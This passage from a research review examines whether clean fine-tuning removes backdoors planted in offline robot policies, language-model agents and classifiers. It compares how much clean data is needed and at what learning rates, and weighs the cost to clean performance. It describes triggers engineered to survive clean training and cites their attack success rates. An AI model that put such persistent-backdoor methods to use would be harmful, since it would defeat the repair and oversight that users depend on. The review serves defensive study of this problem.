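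Overlap between the attacker's data and the user's data may also matter. In an earlier version of the experiment, the two partly overlapped, and attack success after fine-tuning was 40 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 49 percent for the smallest. With entirely separate tasks, the rates were 20 and 8 percent. Other details of the data also changed between the versions, so the overlap may not have caused the difference. If it did, it was probably through shared tasks, because only two complete trajectories appeared in both datasets.

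Zhan and colleagues link survival to two properties of the model at release. One is the strength of the backdoor, meaning the probability the model assigns to the malicious response when the trigger is present. The other is the direction of the first clean updates, discussed earlier. Among models with backdoors of similar strength, the backdoor generally survived better when the clean updates opposed it less. When the researchers adjusted both properties before release to favor the backdoor, attack success after fine-tuning rose from 8 to 21 percent for the smallest model, from 20 to 74 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 7 to 37 percent for the largest. They could vary the two properties only approximately, so the experiments don't show how much each contributes alone.

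The result for the largest model is limited evidence because planting the backdoor cut the share of software problems the model could solve from 33.7 to 6.7 percent. An attacker who wanted people to use the model would have to avoid such damage, and fine-tuning might affect a less damaging backdoor differently.

### Ordinary backdoors and one built to last

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* compares four ways of planting a backdoor in small language models that judge movie reviews. In three of them, the trigger is meant to make the model refuse to answer. The attacker trains the model on 5,000 reviews, 2,000 of them poisoned, and the user then trains it on 5,000 clean ones for three passes. The table shows attack success before and after the user's training.

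| Type of backdoor | 0.5 billion parameters | 1 billion | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger of rare words | 100% → 70% | 87% → 4% | 46% → 0% |
| Trigger optimized for immediate success | 100% → 91% | 100% → 77% | 100% → 4% |
| Direct edit of the weights | 69% → 48% | 49% → 53% | 53% → 54% |
| Trigger chosen to survive clean training | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

The two ordinary kinds of trigger lost between 9 and 100 percent of their original success, so ordinary backdoors tend to fade, but not always by much. After a second round of training on mathematics and programming, the optimized trigger succeeded 15 to 29 percent of the time across the three models. The trigger chosen to survive still succeeded at least 99 percent of the time, although this fell to 67 percent in one model when the second round included no clean reviews.

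The weight-edited backdoor also seems to have lasted, but its figures may be very weak evidence of this. It followed the editing method's original setup and did not use the refusal as its target. If the target was instead one of the two possible verdicts on a review, a model with no backdoor would give that verdict about half the time, so a steady 50 percent would not be evidence of a backdoor. Testing the same trigger on an unpoisoned model would settle this.

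The paper attributes the difference between the triggers to how similar the clean and backdoor gradients are, on a scale from −1 to 1. The similarity was 0.60 for the trigger that survived and 0.20 for the fixed trigger. A positive value should mean that clean training strengthens the backdoor, but the fixed trigger's success rate fell from 100 to 70 percent. The paper uses gradients with respect to the output of the model's last layer, not the weights, which may be why the sign is misleading.

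This way of choosing a trigger gave perfect survival on movie reviews, but not in agents. When Zhan and colleagues adapted it to their 7-billion-parameter agent, the attack succeeded 52 percent of the time after clean fine-tuning, compared with 40 percent for their ordinary trigger on the same data.

### What carries over to offline reinforcement learning?

These results bear on two of the explanations for the different outcomes of the BAFFLE and TrojanTO experiments. The first is that BAFFLE's backdoor survived because most of its policies had learned with a critic. The robot and language agents learned by imitation, and some of their backdoors survived almost completely, so a critic is not necessary for survival. The second is that TrojanTO's backdoor was easy to remove because the attacker added it to a finished policy. Zhan and colleagues also added theirs to finished models, with only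 1,000 updates, and the strengthened version in the 7-billion-parameter model kept 74 percent of its success, so adding a backdoor late is not enough to make it fragile. Both factors could still matter in small policies, where nobody has tested them separately.

In principle, a backdoor's location should matter in offline policies too, since fine-tuning can remove only what it changes. But a small policy may have no part that stays largely unchanged during fine-tuning. A large robot model has general abilities from its original training, and a new task requires little change to them. An offline policy is usually a network of a few layers that learned a single task from scratch, and fine-tuning it for a new robot might change every layer considerably.

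In BAFFLE's test, by contrast, the policies' errors on the clean data were probably small from the start, so fine-tuning may have changed the weights little in any layer. An ordinary backdoor could then have survived for much the same reason as INFUSE's, without any special effort by the attacker. This is a conjecture, but researchers could easily check it by comparing each layer's weights before and after fine-tuning.

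The percentages do not carry over. Ordinary backdoors in the robot models faded as the models learned new tasks, which requires larger changes than further practice on an old one. The robot experiments also count completed tasks, which can miss a partial repair that a return would show.

Imitation-trained agents are a reasonable guide to what can happen with behavior-cloned policies and Decision Transformers, which learn directly from the recorded actions. They are a poorer guide to critic-based methods, especially BCQ, whose critic still chooses among candidate actions after deployment. The source of the clean data also matters. Fine-tuning a downloaded policy on recordings from a different robot is closer to what Zhou and colleagues' users do, while fine-tuning it on more data from the original source repeats BAFFLE's test.

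## What sets the amount of clean data needed for removal?

No published study appears to have varied the amount of clean data used to fine-tune a backdoored offline policy and measured how much of the backdoor remained. BAFFLE and TrojanTO each fine-tuned on only one amount, and *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, from November 2025, leaves backdoor removal to future work. Any answer therefore has to come from related systems and from calculation. Both suggest that the number of clean transitions matters less than what those transitions contain and how far training on them moves the weights.

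### The closest experiment

In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) varied how much clean data they used to repair a backdoored world model. A world model is a learned simulator that predicts how the environment changes after each action, and a policy can be trained inside it. They planted the backdoor in a world model for a simulated walking robot, so that any policy trained inside it would take the attacker's chosen action when a patch appeared in the camera image. Before repair, the policy scored 961 without the patch and 42 with it.

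They then fine-tuned the world model on two amounts of clean data at three learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each weight update) and trained a new policy inside each fine-tuned model. They did the same with unpoisoned world models for comparison.

| Clean data | Learning rate | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Unpoisoned model, no trigger | Unpoisoned model, trigger |
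|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.0001 | 952 | 17 | 957 | 955 |
| Full | 0.001 | 811 | 65 | 863 | 846 |
| Full | 0.003 | 648 | 670 | 156 | 121 |
| Low | 0.0001 | 964 | 49 | 957 | 954 |
| Low | 0.001 | 959 | 120 | 890 | 865 |
| Low | 0.003 | 52 | 59 | 51 | 43 |

At the two lower learning rates, fine-tuning closed less than 9 percent of the gap between clean and triggered return, and the smaller dataset did slightly better than the larger one. At the highest rate, fine-tuning on the larger dataset closed 68 percent of the gap, but fine-tuning on the smaller one ruined the policy, which no longer worked even without the trigger.

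The learning rate clearly mattered more than the amount of data in this experiment, but the comparison of amounts is weak. Riaño and colleagues don't say how large the two datasets were. If they used the same number of updates for both, the model also trained more often on each record in the smaller dataset.

The one successful repair is also hard to trust. After the same treatment, an unpoisoned model's score fell to 156, while the poisoned model still scored 648. We would expect the treatment to harm both about equally, so chance in training probably accounts for hundreds of points of this gap.

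As with TrojanTO, whether the backdoor counts as removed also depends on how removal is measured. In another of their tests, a planner searches inside the world model for the best actions to move a robot arm. Clean fine-tuning reduced the share of triggered steps that closely followed the attacker's action from 95 to 39 percent. Yet the arm then completed 81 percent of its tasks without the trigger and only 8 percent with it, no more than before fine-tuning. The trigger alone doesn't explain the failures, because an unpoisoned model completed 52 percent of its tasks with the same trigger.

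### What does "more fine-tuning" mean?

More fine-tuning can mean adding distinct transitions, running more updates or raising the learning rate. All three affect how far the weights move, but in different ways.

The number of updates and the number of transitions together determine how often the policy trains on each transition:

> passes through the data = updates × batch size / distinct transitions.

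For the distance, suppose that every update moves the weights by about the same amount, η, which is proportional to the learning rate. This is roughly how the Adam optimizer behaves. After N updates, the distance from the starting point is

After N updates at learning rate η, the policy's weights have moved a distance of about η × N if all the updates point the same way, and about η × √N if their directions are random.

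A tenfold higher learning rate moves the weights 10 times as far, whether the updates all point the same way or in random directions. Ten times as many updates also move them 10 times as far if the updates point the same way, but only about 3 times as far if their directions are random. Long fine-tuning is closer to the random case, because once a policy fits the clean data well, most of what remains in its updates is noise. This may be why the learning rate had such a visible effect on the world models. However, the weights can move a long way without bringing the triggered action any closer to normal.

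More updates on a tiny dataset also can't replace more data. Suppose one clean transition in 100,000 resembles a triggered one, and two users each run 10,000 updates on batches of 100.

| | Small dataset | Large dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct transitions | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Passes through the data | 100 | 1 |
| Chance that it contains a trigger-like transition | about 10% | over 99.99% |

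Both users do the same amount of computation, but the small dataset probably contains nothing that resembles the trigger, and in that case even a thousand passes would not help. With each pass, the policy would fit those 10,000 transitions more closely, including their noise. On the larger dataset, the policy keeps making errors it has not yet corrected. Zhan and colleagues' software agents followed this pattern, since thousands of extra updates on old trajectories barely weakened the backdoor and new trajectories nearly removed it.

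### How many clean transitions would include a trigger-like one?

If a randomly chosen clean transition resembles a triggered one with probability p, the chance that n independent transitions include at least one such case is

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this equal to 95 percent gives

> n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

For p = 0.00001, a user would need about 300,000 transitions, three times as many as the BAFFLE test used on Half-Cheetah.

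A trigger can be this rare even when each of its values is ordinary, like the three median velocity readings that Gong and colleagues used. Suppose that a reading matches the trigger if it lies in the middle 2 percent of its recorded values. If the three readings vary independently, then

> p = 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008.

We would expect 0.8 matches in 100,000 transitions, and the chance of finding any match at all would be about 55 percent.

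A robot's joints move together, however, so the readings are unlikely to be independent. The answer changes enormously with the way they are related.

| Relation between the three readings | p | Expected matches in 100,000 transitions | Transitions for a 95% chance of one match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.000008 | 0.8 | about 375,000 |
| Partly linked: once one reading matches, each of the others matches 20% of the time | 0.0008 | 80 | about 3,700 |
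| Always match together | 0.02 | 2,000 | about 150 |
| Never all match at once | 0 | 0 | No amount is enough |

The last row is a real possibility for a walking robot. In a regular gait, one joint may always be moving fast when another is nearly still, so three speeds that are each ordinary might never occur at the same moment. A researcher who knows the trigger can find p directly by counting the matches in the recorded data.

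The formula also assumes that transitions are independent, but consecutive steps of a trajectory look alike. If matches come in runs of five steps, a user needs about five times as many transitions as in the independent case, or nearly 1.9 million, to be equally sure of finding one run. A hundred varied trajectories should therefore give better coverage than ten long ones with the same total number of steps.

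The 2 percent band is the most arbitrary part of the calculation. With a 10 percent band, p rises to 0.001 and the expected number of matches in 100,000 transitions rises from 0.8 to 100. The right width depends on how sharply the network distinguishes the trigger from similar readings. Small random changes to BAFFLE's trigger hardly altered the average damage, so the backdoor seems to respond to a range of values. This makes a wider band plausible, and clean data may contain more useful counterexamples than the 2 percent band implies.

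One match is only a minimum. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the dataset contained one to three corrective trajectories, which paired the trigger with the original actions, for every poisoned one. These corrective trajectories made up 5 to 10 percent of the dataset, or at least tens of thousands of transitions. The trigger still reduced the return of two of the six policies, by roughly a fifth in one and a quarter in the other. Fine-tuning might need fewer corrective examples because no poisoned records would counteract them, but a single match among 100,000 transitions is unlikely to be enough.

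### Dose curves from language models

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) comes closest to showing how attack success changes with the amount of clean data. One experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase followed them, then continued training it on ordinary, harmless instructions. Attack success fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples, regardless of how many poisoned ones the model had seen. At the stated batch size of 32, that is about 3,100 updates, but a caption gives 32,000 steps. This discrepancy makes it risky to convert the result into a number of updates for another model.

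The same work also tested a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with a trigger that made it switch from English to German. Near the end of its original training, the model trained on five batches of poisoned text, then on nearly 1,000 batches of clean text (about a million passages). Attack success declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, and the backdoor still partly worked at the end.

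With a logarithmic decline, going from 10 to 100 updates removes about as much of the backdoor as going from 100 to 1,000. Each further reduction of that size takes ten times as much data as the last, so a user who sees rapid progress at first could badly underestimate how much data full removal will take. However, the learning rate was at its lowest by this stage of training, which may have slowed the decline.

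The curves for different backdoors can also cross. When the researchers planted the German-switching backdoor with three mixtures of clean and poisoned data, it started with a success rate close to 100 percent each time. One version weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 clean updates. A short fine-tuning trial therefore can't reliably show which backdoor will last longer.

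Far fewer examples were needed when they countered the backdoor's behavior. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had a similar German-switching backdoor, on German questions with English answers. These examples lacked the trigger but trained the model to stop replying in German. About 100 brought attack success below 30 percent, though not to zero. The models and backdoors differ too much to conclude that one such example is as effective as a thousand ordinary ones, but the behavior the examples train clearly matters a great deal.

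The counterpart for a robot would be an untriggered state in which the policy already tends toward the attacker's bad action and the recording shows a better one. A competent policy has few such states, so ordinary recordings may provide little such correction. Someone who doesn't know what the attacker wants also can't select these states.

### Dose curves from classifiers and watermarks

Each classifier experiment described earlier used only one size of clean dataset, so none shows how removal depends on the amount of data. Using a larger share of the clean data doesn't ensure removal. Training on 1% of it was enough to remove WaNet's backdoor, but most of another group's models were still inclined to predict the attacker's label after training on all of it.

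The effect of the learning rate is easier to trace, partly because of research on watermarks, which are hidden behaviors (often backdoors) that a model's owner plants to prove ownership. *Customized Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks via Label Distribution Perturbation* (2022) fine-tuned image classifiers containing eight kinds of watermark at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01. All eight watermarks were weaker at the higher rate, but by very different amounts. WNN, which works like a backdoor, fell from 100 to 52 percent, while RIGA fell only from 100 to 99 percent. The higher rate did not reduce the WNN classifier's ordinary accuracy, which was 90.7 percent at the lower rate and 92.4 percent at the higher one.

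More recent evidence comes from federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model and some may be attackers. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) raised the honest participants' learning rate from 0.05 to as much as 0.5, which shortened the backdoor's lifespan by up to 79.8 percent. Even a rate of 0.2 shortened it significantly, with similar accuracy on the main task.

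In a counterexample from language models, *Watermarking Pre-trained Language Models with Backdooring* (2022) varied the learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.001 and the batch size from 8 to 128, and the backdoor watermark hardly changed. At the highest learning rate, the model failed to learn its new task at all. A user therefore can't count on finding a learning rate that removes the backdoor and still lets the model learn.

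### Which other factors have evidence behind them?

Besides the training settings, six properties of the policy, the attack and the clean data might determine how much clean data a user needs. The table lists them roughly in order of how directly the evidence applies to offline policies.

| Factor | Where researchers have measured its effect | Apparent effect on removal |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of trigger-like states | Offline policies, but only in training from scratch | More coverage weakens the backdoor |
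| Type of trigger | Classifiers and language models | Large but hard to predict |
| Match between clean and original data | Classifiers and language models | A close match can preserve the backdoor |
| Poisoning rate | Classifiers, graph networks and multimodal models | Different directions in different studies |
| Model size | Language models | Different directions in different studies |
| Type of learner | Not measured separately | Inferred from how the algorithms work |

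**Coverage.** Wang and colleagues tested coverage in offline policies with their deletion experiments, but they retrained each policy instead of fine-tuning it. A result from live training also suggests that coverage matters. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), opponents trigger a game-playing agent's backdoor by making certain moves. The researchers trained the agent for another 64,000 steps against normal players, and the trigger's success rate fell by only 5 percent. The agent kept gathering new experience, so a shortage of fresh data can't explain the result. Presumably, the normal players rarely or never made the triggering moves.

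**Type of trigger.** *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* shows that the same clean training can nearly disable one trigger and leave another fully effective in the same model. A trigger can also last without unusual content. The trigger in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) is the length of the input, and the attack still succeeded about 40 percent of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task, sorting news articles.

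For offline policies, the only evidence is about planting backdoors. Dai and colleagues tried different sets of three sensor readings as the trigger, and the success rate on Half-Cheetah ranged from 92 percent to zero. The choice of readings could plausibly matter as much for removal, particularly since it determines how often clean data resemble the trigger.

**Match between clean and original data.** Fine-tuning on clean data from the original source can help preserve a backdoor. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) found that classifiers whose watermark had faded during fine-tuning could recover it when they trained on the original data again. Recovery depended on the type of trigger, the model and the learning rate, and occurred only if the weights had not moved too far. Similarly, the backdoor in one of the language models described earlier returned to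 full strength when the new training included clean reviews of the original kind.

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar data should move the policy's weights further because the policy has more to learn, but such data may also contain fewer states that resemble the trigger. No experiment on offline policies has compared unfamiliar data with data from the original source, and BAFFLE's test used only the latter.

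Min and colleagues found that backdoors in classifiers were harder to remove when the poisoning rate was only 0.5 or 1 percent. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the opposite trend at rates from 10 to 50 percent, with attack success after standard defenses generally rising with the poisoning rate. The paper's own defense kept attack success below 3 percent at all of these rates. It generates training examples that pair the trigger with normal behavior, and a higher poisoning rate yields more of them. In graph networks, *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) reduced attack success to about 10 percent at every rate, using a form of distillation instead of plain fine-tuning.

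These results could be consistent if backdoors are hardest to remove at very low and very high poisoning rates. The first clean updates barely oppose the backdoor when the rate is very low, and the backdoor may be stronger when the rate is very high. This is speculative, because the studies used different models and repair methods. The share of poisoned data may also be the wrong quantity to study. In the language-model experiments with Llama and Pythia, planting a backdoor depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned only policies with a poisoning rate of 10 percent, so their results can't show whether either quantity matters for offline policies.

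**Model size.** In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, a trigger optimized for immediate success survived clean training much better in the smallest model than in the largest. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the attacker poisoned 0.1 percent of the text used for initial training, and attack success increased with model size. In models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the stronger of two poison designs survived later training on clean demonstrations, on preferences between answers and by reinforcement learning.

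The attackers acted at different stages and used different triggers, so size may not explain why the trends differ. Neither trend is a good guide to offline policies, which are usually far smaller.

Critic-based policies may need different clean data from behavior-cloned ones because their updates also depend on estimated rewards, but this is an inference. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, deleting the corrective trajectories increased the trigger's damage much less for the two IQL policies than for the other four, possibly because IQL had learned less from those trajectories. However, the share of poisoned and corrective trajectories also varied between these policies, so the algorithm may not be responsible for the difference.

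## How much clean return does removal cost?

Fine-tuning that changes the weights enough to weaken a backdoor can also damage the skills that depend on those weights. Plotting attack success rate against clean return during fine-tuning gives a curve, with one point for each step at which the user could stop. Ideally, attack success falls to zero while clean return stays level, but the two can also fall together, so that the backdoor disappears only after the policy has lost most of its skills.

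The experiments on small policies reveal little about the shape of this curve. BAFFLE and BACKDOORL do not report clean performance after fine-tuning, and TrojanTO tests only one stopping point. The best evidence comes from a robot model.

### Three points on one curve

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* reports both values at three stages of clean fine-tuning. The attacker replaced 5 of the 500 LIBERO-Spatial demonstrations (1 percent) and trained OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, on the result. The backdoor makes the robot ignore its instructions when a certain cup is on the table and put that cup on a plate. Each version of the model ran 500 episodes without the cup and 500 with it.

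| Clean fine-tuning | Clean success | Attack success | Attack success ÷ clean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 86.4% | 0.91 |
| 1,000 steps | 94.6% | 77.4% | 0.82 |
| 5,000 steps | 90.2% | 73.4% | 0.81 |

The first 1,000 steps lowered attack success by 9.0 points and clean success by 0.6 points, a loss of about 0.07 points of clean success for each point of attack success removed. The next 4,000 steps lowered attack success by 4.0 points and clean success by 4.4 points, a loss of 1.1 points for each point removed, or about 16 times the earlier rate.

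These exchange rates are very imprecise. The ranges below are approximate 95 percent intervals that treat the episodes as independent.

| Stage | Fall in clean success | Fall in attack success |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 steps | 0.6 points (−2.1 to 3.3) | 9.0 points (4.3 to 13.7) |
| Next 4,000 steps | 4.4 points (1.1 to 7.7) | 4.0 points (−1.3 to 9.3) |

The first stage may not have reduced clean return, and the second may not have removed any of the backdoor. Even if the stages did not truly differ, random variation between episodes would produce a difference this large about 9 percent of the time. The intervals also leave out variation between fine-tuning runs, which could be larger.

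The later fall in attack success probably has little to do with the backdoor. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* attributes part of the decline to a general loss of manipulation skill. The attack counts as successful only if the robot grasps the cup, lifts it, releases it and leaves it standing on the plate, so a clumsier robot is also worse at the attacker's task. Dividing attack success by clean success roughly corrects for this, assuming that clumsiness harms both tasks equally. The ratio falls from 0.91 to 0.82 in the first 1,000 steps and then hardly changes, which suggests that the last 4,000 steps made the robot clumsier but barely weakened the backdoor.

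Slightly blurring the camera images, without changing the model, did at least as well as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. It lowered attack success to 72.6 percent and clean success to 91.0 percent.

The robot can also fail its user's task when the attack fails. Before fine-tuning, it completed the attacker's task in 86.4 percent of triggered episodes and failed the user's task in 96.2 percent. The failure rate on the user's task is missing for the fine-tuned models, so some of the apparent repair could come from episodes in which the robot failed both tasks, for example by picking up the cup and dropping it.

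### Why does clean training lower clean return?

Fine-tuning on a small clean dataset can cause overfitting. In *Importance of Empirical Sample Complexity Analysis for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Arnob, Islam and Precup (2021) trained several algorithms on 1 million, 100,000 and 5,000 expert transitions. In nearly every task, TD3+BC performed best with the largest dataset and worst with the smallest. Of the algorithms trained on 5,000 transitions, it matched the recorded actions most closely on its training data and least closely on held-out data. These policies started from random weights. A fine-tuned policy starts with useful skills, but enough passes through a few trajectories could erode them through similar overfitting.

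Training on clean data can also produce bad behavior. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained robot arms to put a ball in a basket. Each demonstration began with a few seconds before the human operator moved. With one type of model trained on these recordings, the arm never left its starting position in 106 of 110 episodes. After Cowling cut the idle seconds from the same demonstrations, this happened in only 15 of 150. Nobody had tampered with the original recordings, and a user might well have trusted them. If the clean data come from a less skilled operator or a different robot, fine-tuning can similarly make a good policy worse.

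Fine-tuning on a small clean set also creates a problem for critic-based policies, because the set covers fewer actions than the original dataset. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) notes that a critic's errors on actions the data barely cover compound during training. During fine-tuning, CQL could start to penalize good actions that appeared in the original dataset but not in the clean set.

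Returns can fall even with plenty of clean data. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), TD3+BC's total score on the standard simulated robots was 597.7 at the end of training, 19 percent below its best score of 737.8. The best score is somewhat inflated because it is taken from lucky moments, but the gap suggests how much return a user could lose by stopping at the wrong time.

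### Would a new policy be better?

The user could also discard the suspect policy and train a new one on the clean data alone, which avoids the backdoor if the data and the starting weights are trustworthy.

For the robot with the cup, training the public base model on clean demonstrations would be better than fine-tuning the poisoned policy, if the user had enough of them. In published evaluations, OpenVLA-OFT models trained only on clean data completed 97.6 percent of the LIBERO-Spatial tasks and never carried out the attacker's task. That is better than all three points on the fine-tuning curve, although the evaluation procedures may have differed slightly. A user with the 495 untouched demonstrations and the base model would have no reason to repair the poisoned policy.

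A new policy trained on much less data may perform poorly. *Look Beneath the Surface* (2023) trained standard algorithms on full datasets of 1 million transitions and on random subsets of 10,000, about as many as Dai and colleagues used to fine-tune TrojanTO's policy. The scores below are for training on recordings of moderately good policies, where 0 is random behavior and 100 is expert.

| Algorithm | Half-Cheetah, full → 10,000 | Hopper, full → 10,000 | Walker2d, full → 10,000 |
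|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 42.6 → 26.4 | 52.9 → 29.7 | 75.3 → 15.8 |
| TD3+BC | 48.3 → 16.4 | 59.3 → 40.1 | 83.7 → 7.4 |
| CQL | 44.0 → 35.8 | 58.5 → 43.1 | 72.5 → 18.8 |
| IQL | 47.4 → 29.9 | 66.3 → 46.7 | 78.3 → 22.5 |

On Half-Cheetah, the new policies kept between 34 and 81 percent of the full-data score, whereas TrojanTO's fine-tuned policy kept about 92 percent of a clean policy's return. The learners differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that keeping the old weights helped preserve return. On Walker2d, a new policy would lose at least 70 percent of the full-data score with any of the four algorithms. The paper's own algorithm for small datasets did better, scoring 49.7 on Walker2d and 38.4 on Half-Cheetah, so the loss from starting again also depends on the method.

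The advantage of starting from the old weights shrinks quickly as clean data accumulate. *Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning Evaluation Methodologies* (2022) found that most algorithms reached about 90 percent of their final performance with less than half of the data, and that learning stagnated after 20 to 30 percent. BAFFLE's fine-tuning test used clean data equal to 10 percent of the original dataset, which is between the 1 percent at which new policies do badly and the 20 to 30 percent at which more data stop helping. Many of BAFFLE's users might therefore have done nearly as well by training a new policy on the clean data, but nobody trained such policies for comparison.

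Policies that use camera images may lose more return. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022), increasing the dataset from 100,000 to 500,000 observations raised the average return of two reinforcement-learning methods by 32.5 and 42.1 percent. Behavior cloning gained only 10.8 percent, so a user with a behavior-cloned policy might lose less return by retraining it on a small clean set.

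Cowling's robot-arm experiments show where starting from existing weights stops helping. The table compares ACT, an imitation-learning model trained from scratch, with π0.5, which was pretrained on a large collection of robot recordings.

| Demonstrations of the task | ACT, from scratch | π0.5, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| 25 | 11 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| 50 | 18 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
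| 100 | 37 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| 200 | 35 of 40 | 29 of 40 |

Pretraining helped a lot with 12 or 25 demonstrations but did not measurably help with 100. The two models have different designs and the study covers a single task, so the number of demonstrations at which the advantage disappears will differ for other robots. A suspect policy that already knows the user's exact task might keep its advantage at higher demonstration counts than π0.5 did.

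Users of large robot models can also start from a trusted base model instead of random weights. This keeps the general skills and discards only the suspect task training. This approach doesn't help against an attack such as INFUSE, which poisons the base model itself.

### When is fine-tuning worth the risk?

The choice depends on how much better the fine-tuned policy performs and how much harm the remaining backdoor could do. Let q be the share of episodes in which the trigger appears, A the attack success rate after fine-tuning, and H the harm from one successful attack, measured in the same units as the clean return. Fine-tuning is the better choice if

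> clean return of fine-tuned policy − clean return of new policy > q × A × H.

Suppose the new policy would complete 70 percent of its tasks, while the fine-tuned one completes 90.2 percent but has an attack success rate of 73.4 percent. If one successful attack is as bad as 100 failed tasks, fine-tuning is the better choice only if the trigger appears in fewer than about one episode in 360.

A user can estimate the left side of the inequality but not the right, because the user can't measure A without the trigger, and an attacker who can place the trigger decides q. Fine-tuning is therefore easiest to justify when clean data are scarce, when a bad action does limited harm, or when strangers can't easily influence what the policy observes. For a robot working among the public, even a large gain in clean return may not justify fine-tuning.

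### When should training stop?

A user who doesn't know the trigger can measure only clean performance, so stopping when it starts to fall limits the damage but doesn't show how much the backdoor has weakened. With the poisoned OpenVLA-OFT model, a user who stopped after 1,000 steps would have seen almost no drop in clean performance and kept a backdoor that worked 77 percent of the time. A user who accepted a 5-point drop would have trained for 5,000 steps and still had a backdoor that worked 73 percent of the time.

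Even the visible part of the loss takes many trials to measure. A user would need over 400 test episodes for each version of the model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 95.2 to 90.2 percent. A few trials on a real robot are nearly useless for this. When Cowling tested the same model twice on ten episodes, the number of successes differed by 2 on average.

Strictly offline training allows no test runs, which makes it even harder to know when to stop. *NFQ2.0* (2025) trained policies offline to swing up and balance a pole, and two of three training runs visibly deteriorated within 400 updates. It concludes that offline training needs some test runs, especially on a new system.

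The simplest offline substitute is to set aside some clean trajectories and measure how far the policy's actions are from the recorded ones. Arnob and colleagues found that this error tracked the return well on simulated robots. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with the results of 930 trials on a real arm. Among versions of a model that had trained on the same demonstrations, the error did not predict which would succeed more often. Across model types it was misleading, since the type with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials.

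The most common failure was an arm that never started moving, which held-out demonstrations can't reveal because the human operator always moved eventually. They can't reveal a backdoor for much the same reason. Error on held-out demonstrations did predict success for one model once the arm had started moving, and Cowling still recommends using it to decide when to stop training. The recommendation is based on errors that leveled off during training, since only the final models were tested on the robot.

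The choice of error measure also matters when deciding when to stop training. Some robot models learn by removing artificial noise from recorded actions, and their training loss, measured on held-out data, can rise while the actions they produce improve. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended every such run a tenth of the way through.

With CQL, the user can also track the critic's average value on the training data. *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats a rise followed by a fall in this average as a sign of overfitting. Like the held-out error, it indicates only problems with clean performance.

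### What can off-policy evaluation supply?

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from data that some other policy collected. One approach gives more weight to the recorded trajectories that the new policy would have been likely to produce:

The weight of a trajectory is the product of its per-step ratios, where each ratio is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

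If the new policy is 10 percent more likely than the old one to take every recorded action, a trajectory of 1,000 steps gets a weight of more than 10⁴¹. A few trajectories can then dominate the estimate. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the variance grows exponentially with task length. The method also needs the old policy's action probabilities, which robot datasets rarely include.

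Fitted Q-evaluation avoids both problems. It trains a separate critic for the finished policy and averages the critic's values over the starting states. *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) applied it to robot policies on the four LIBERO sets. Its estimates of the true discounted return were off by 2.3 to 5.6 percent when the data included successful and failed attempts by partly trained policies. With successful human demonstrations alone, the errors rose to between 19 and 31 percent, because the critic was trained on too few failures and overestimated the return.

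A fall in clean success from 95.2 to 90.2 percent is a relative change of about 5 percent. The better estimates might be just accurate enough to detect it, but estimates from demonstrations alone would miss it. Estimates for two stages of the same training run may share much of their error, which would make it easier to tell which stage is better. Deng and colleagues ranked such stages fairly accurately, but they chose stages with clearly different success rates. Estimating success by running the policy inside a learned simulator is no more precise. Estimates from the simulator in *DreamTrue* (2026) were off by 7 points on average, and those from a comparison model were off by 13.

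The user also has to know when to trust the estimate. According to *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier work that used fitted Q-evaluation to choose between policies substantially overestimated returns in several domains and had no principled way to tell when an estimate was unreliable. Tuning the evaluation method also required live trials, so it doesn't help a user who can't run any.

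None of these methods can estimate the triggered return from clean data. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, off-policy evaluation needs data that cover the situations the evaluated policy would encounter. Clean recordings lack the trigger and may contain few of the states that follow a bad action.

Knowing the trigger would only partly solve this. The user could add the trigger to a recorded observation, see which action the policy takes, and use the critic to estimate that action's value in the original state. But if the critic was trained on clean data, that data may not include the action. Deng and colleagues tested a similar case with a policy that acted at random and never completed a task. The critic valued this policy about as highly as the trained ones, so its estimate for the attacker's action could be just as wrong.

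If someone can produce triggered observations, they are more useful for training than for evaluation. *TMT* (2026) trained backdoored robot models to take their normal actions with the trigger present. This restored triggered success to between 92.2 and 95.5 percent and changed clean success by at most 2.2 percent.

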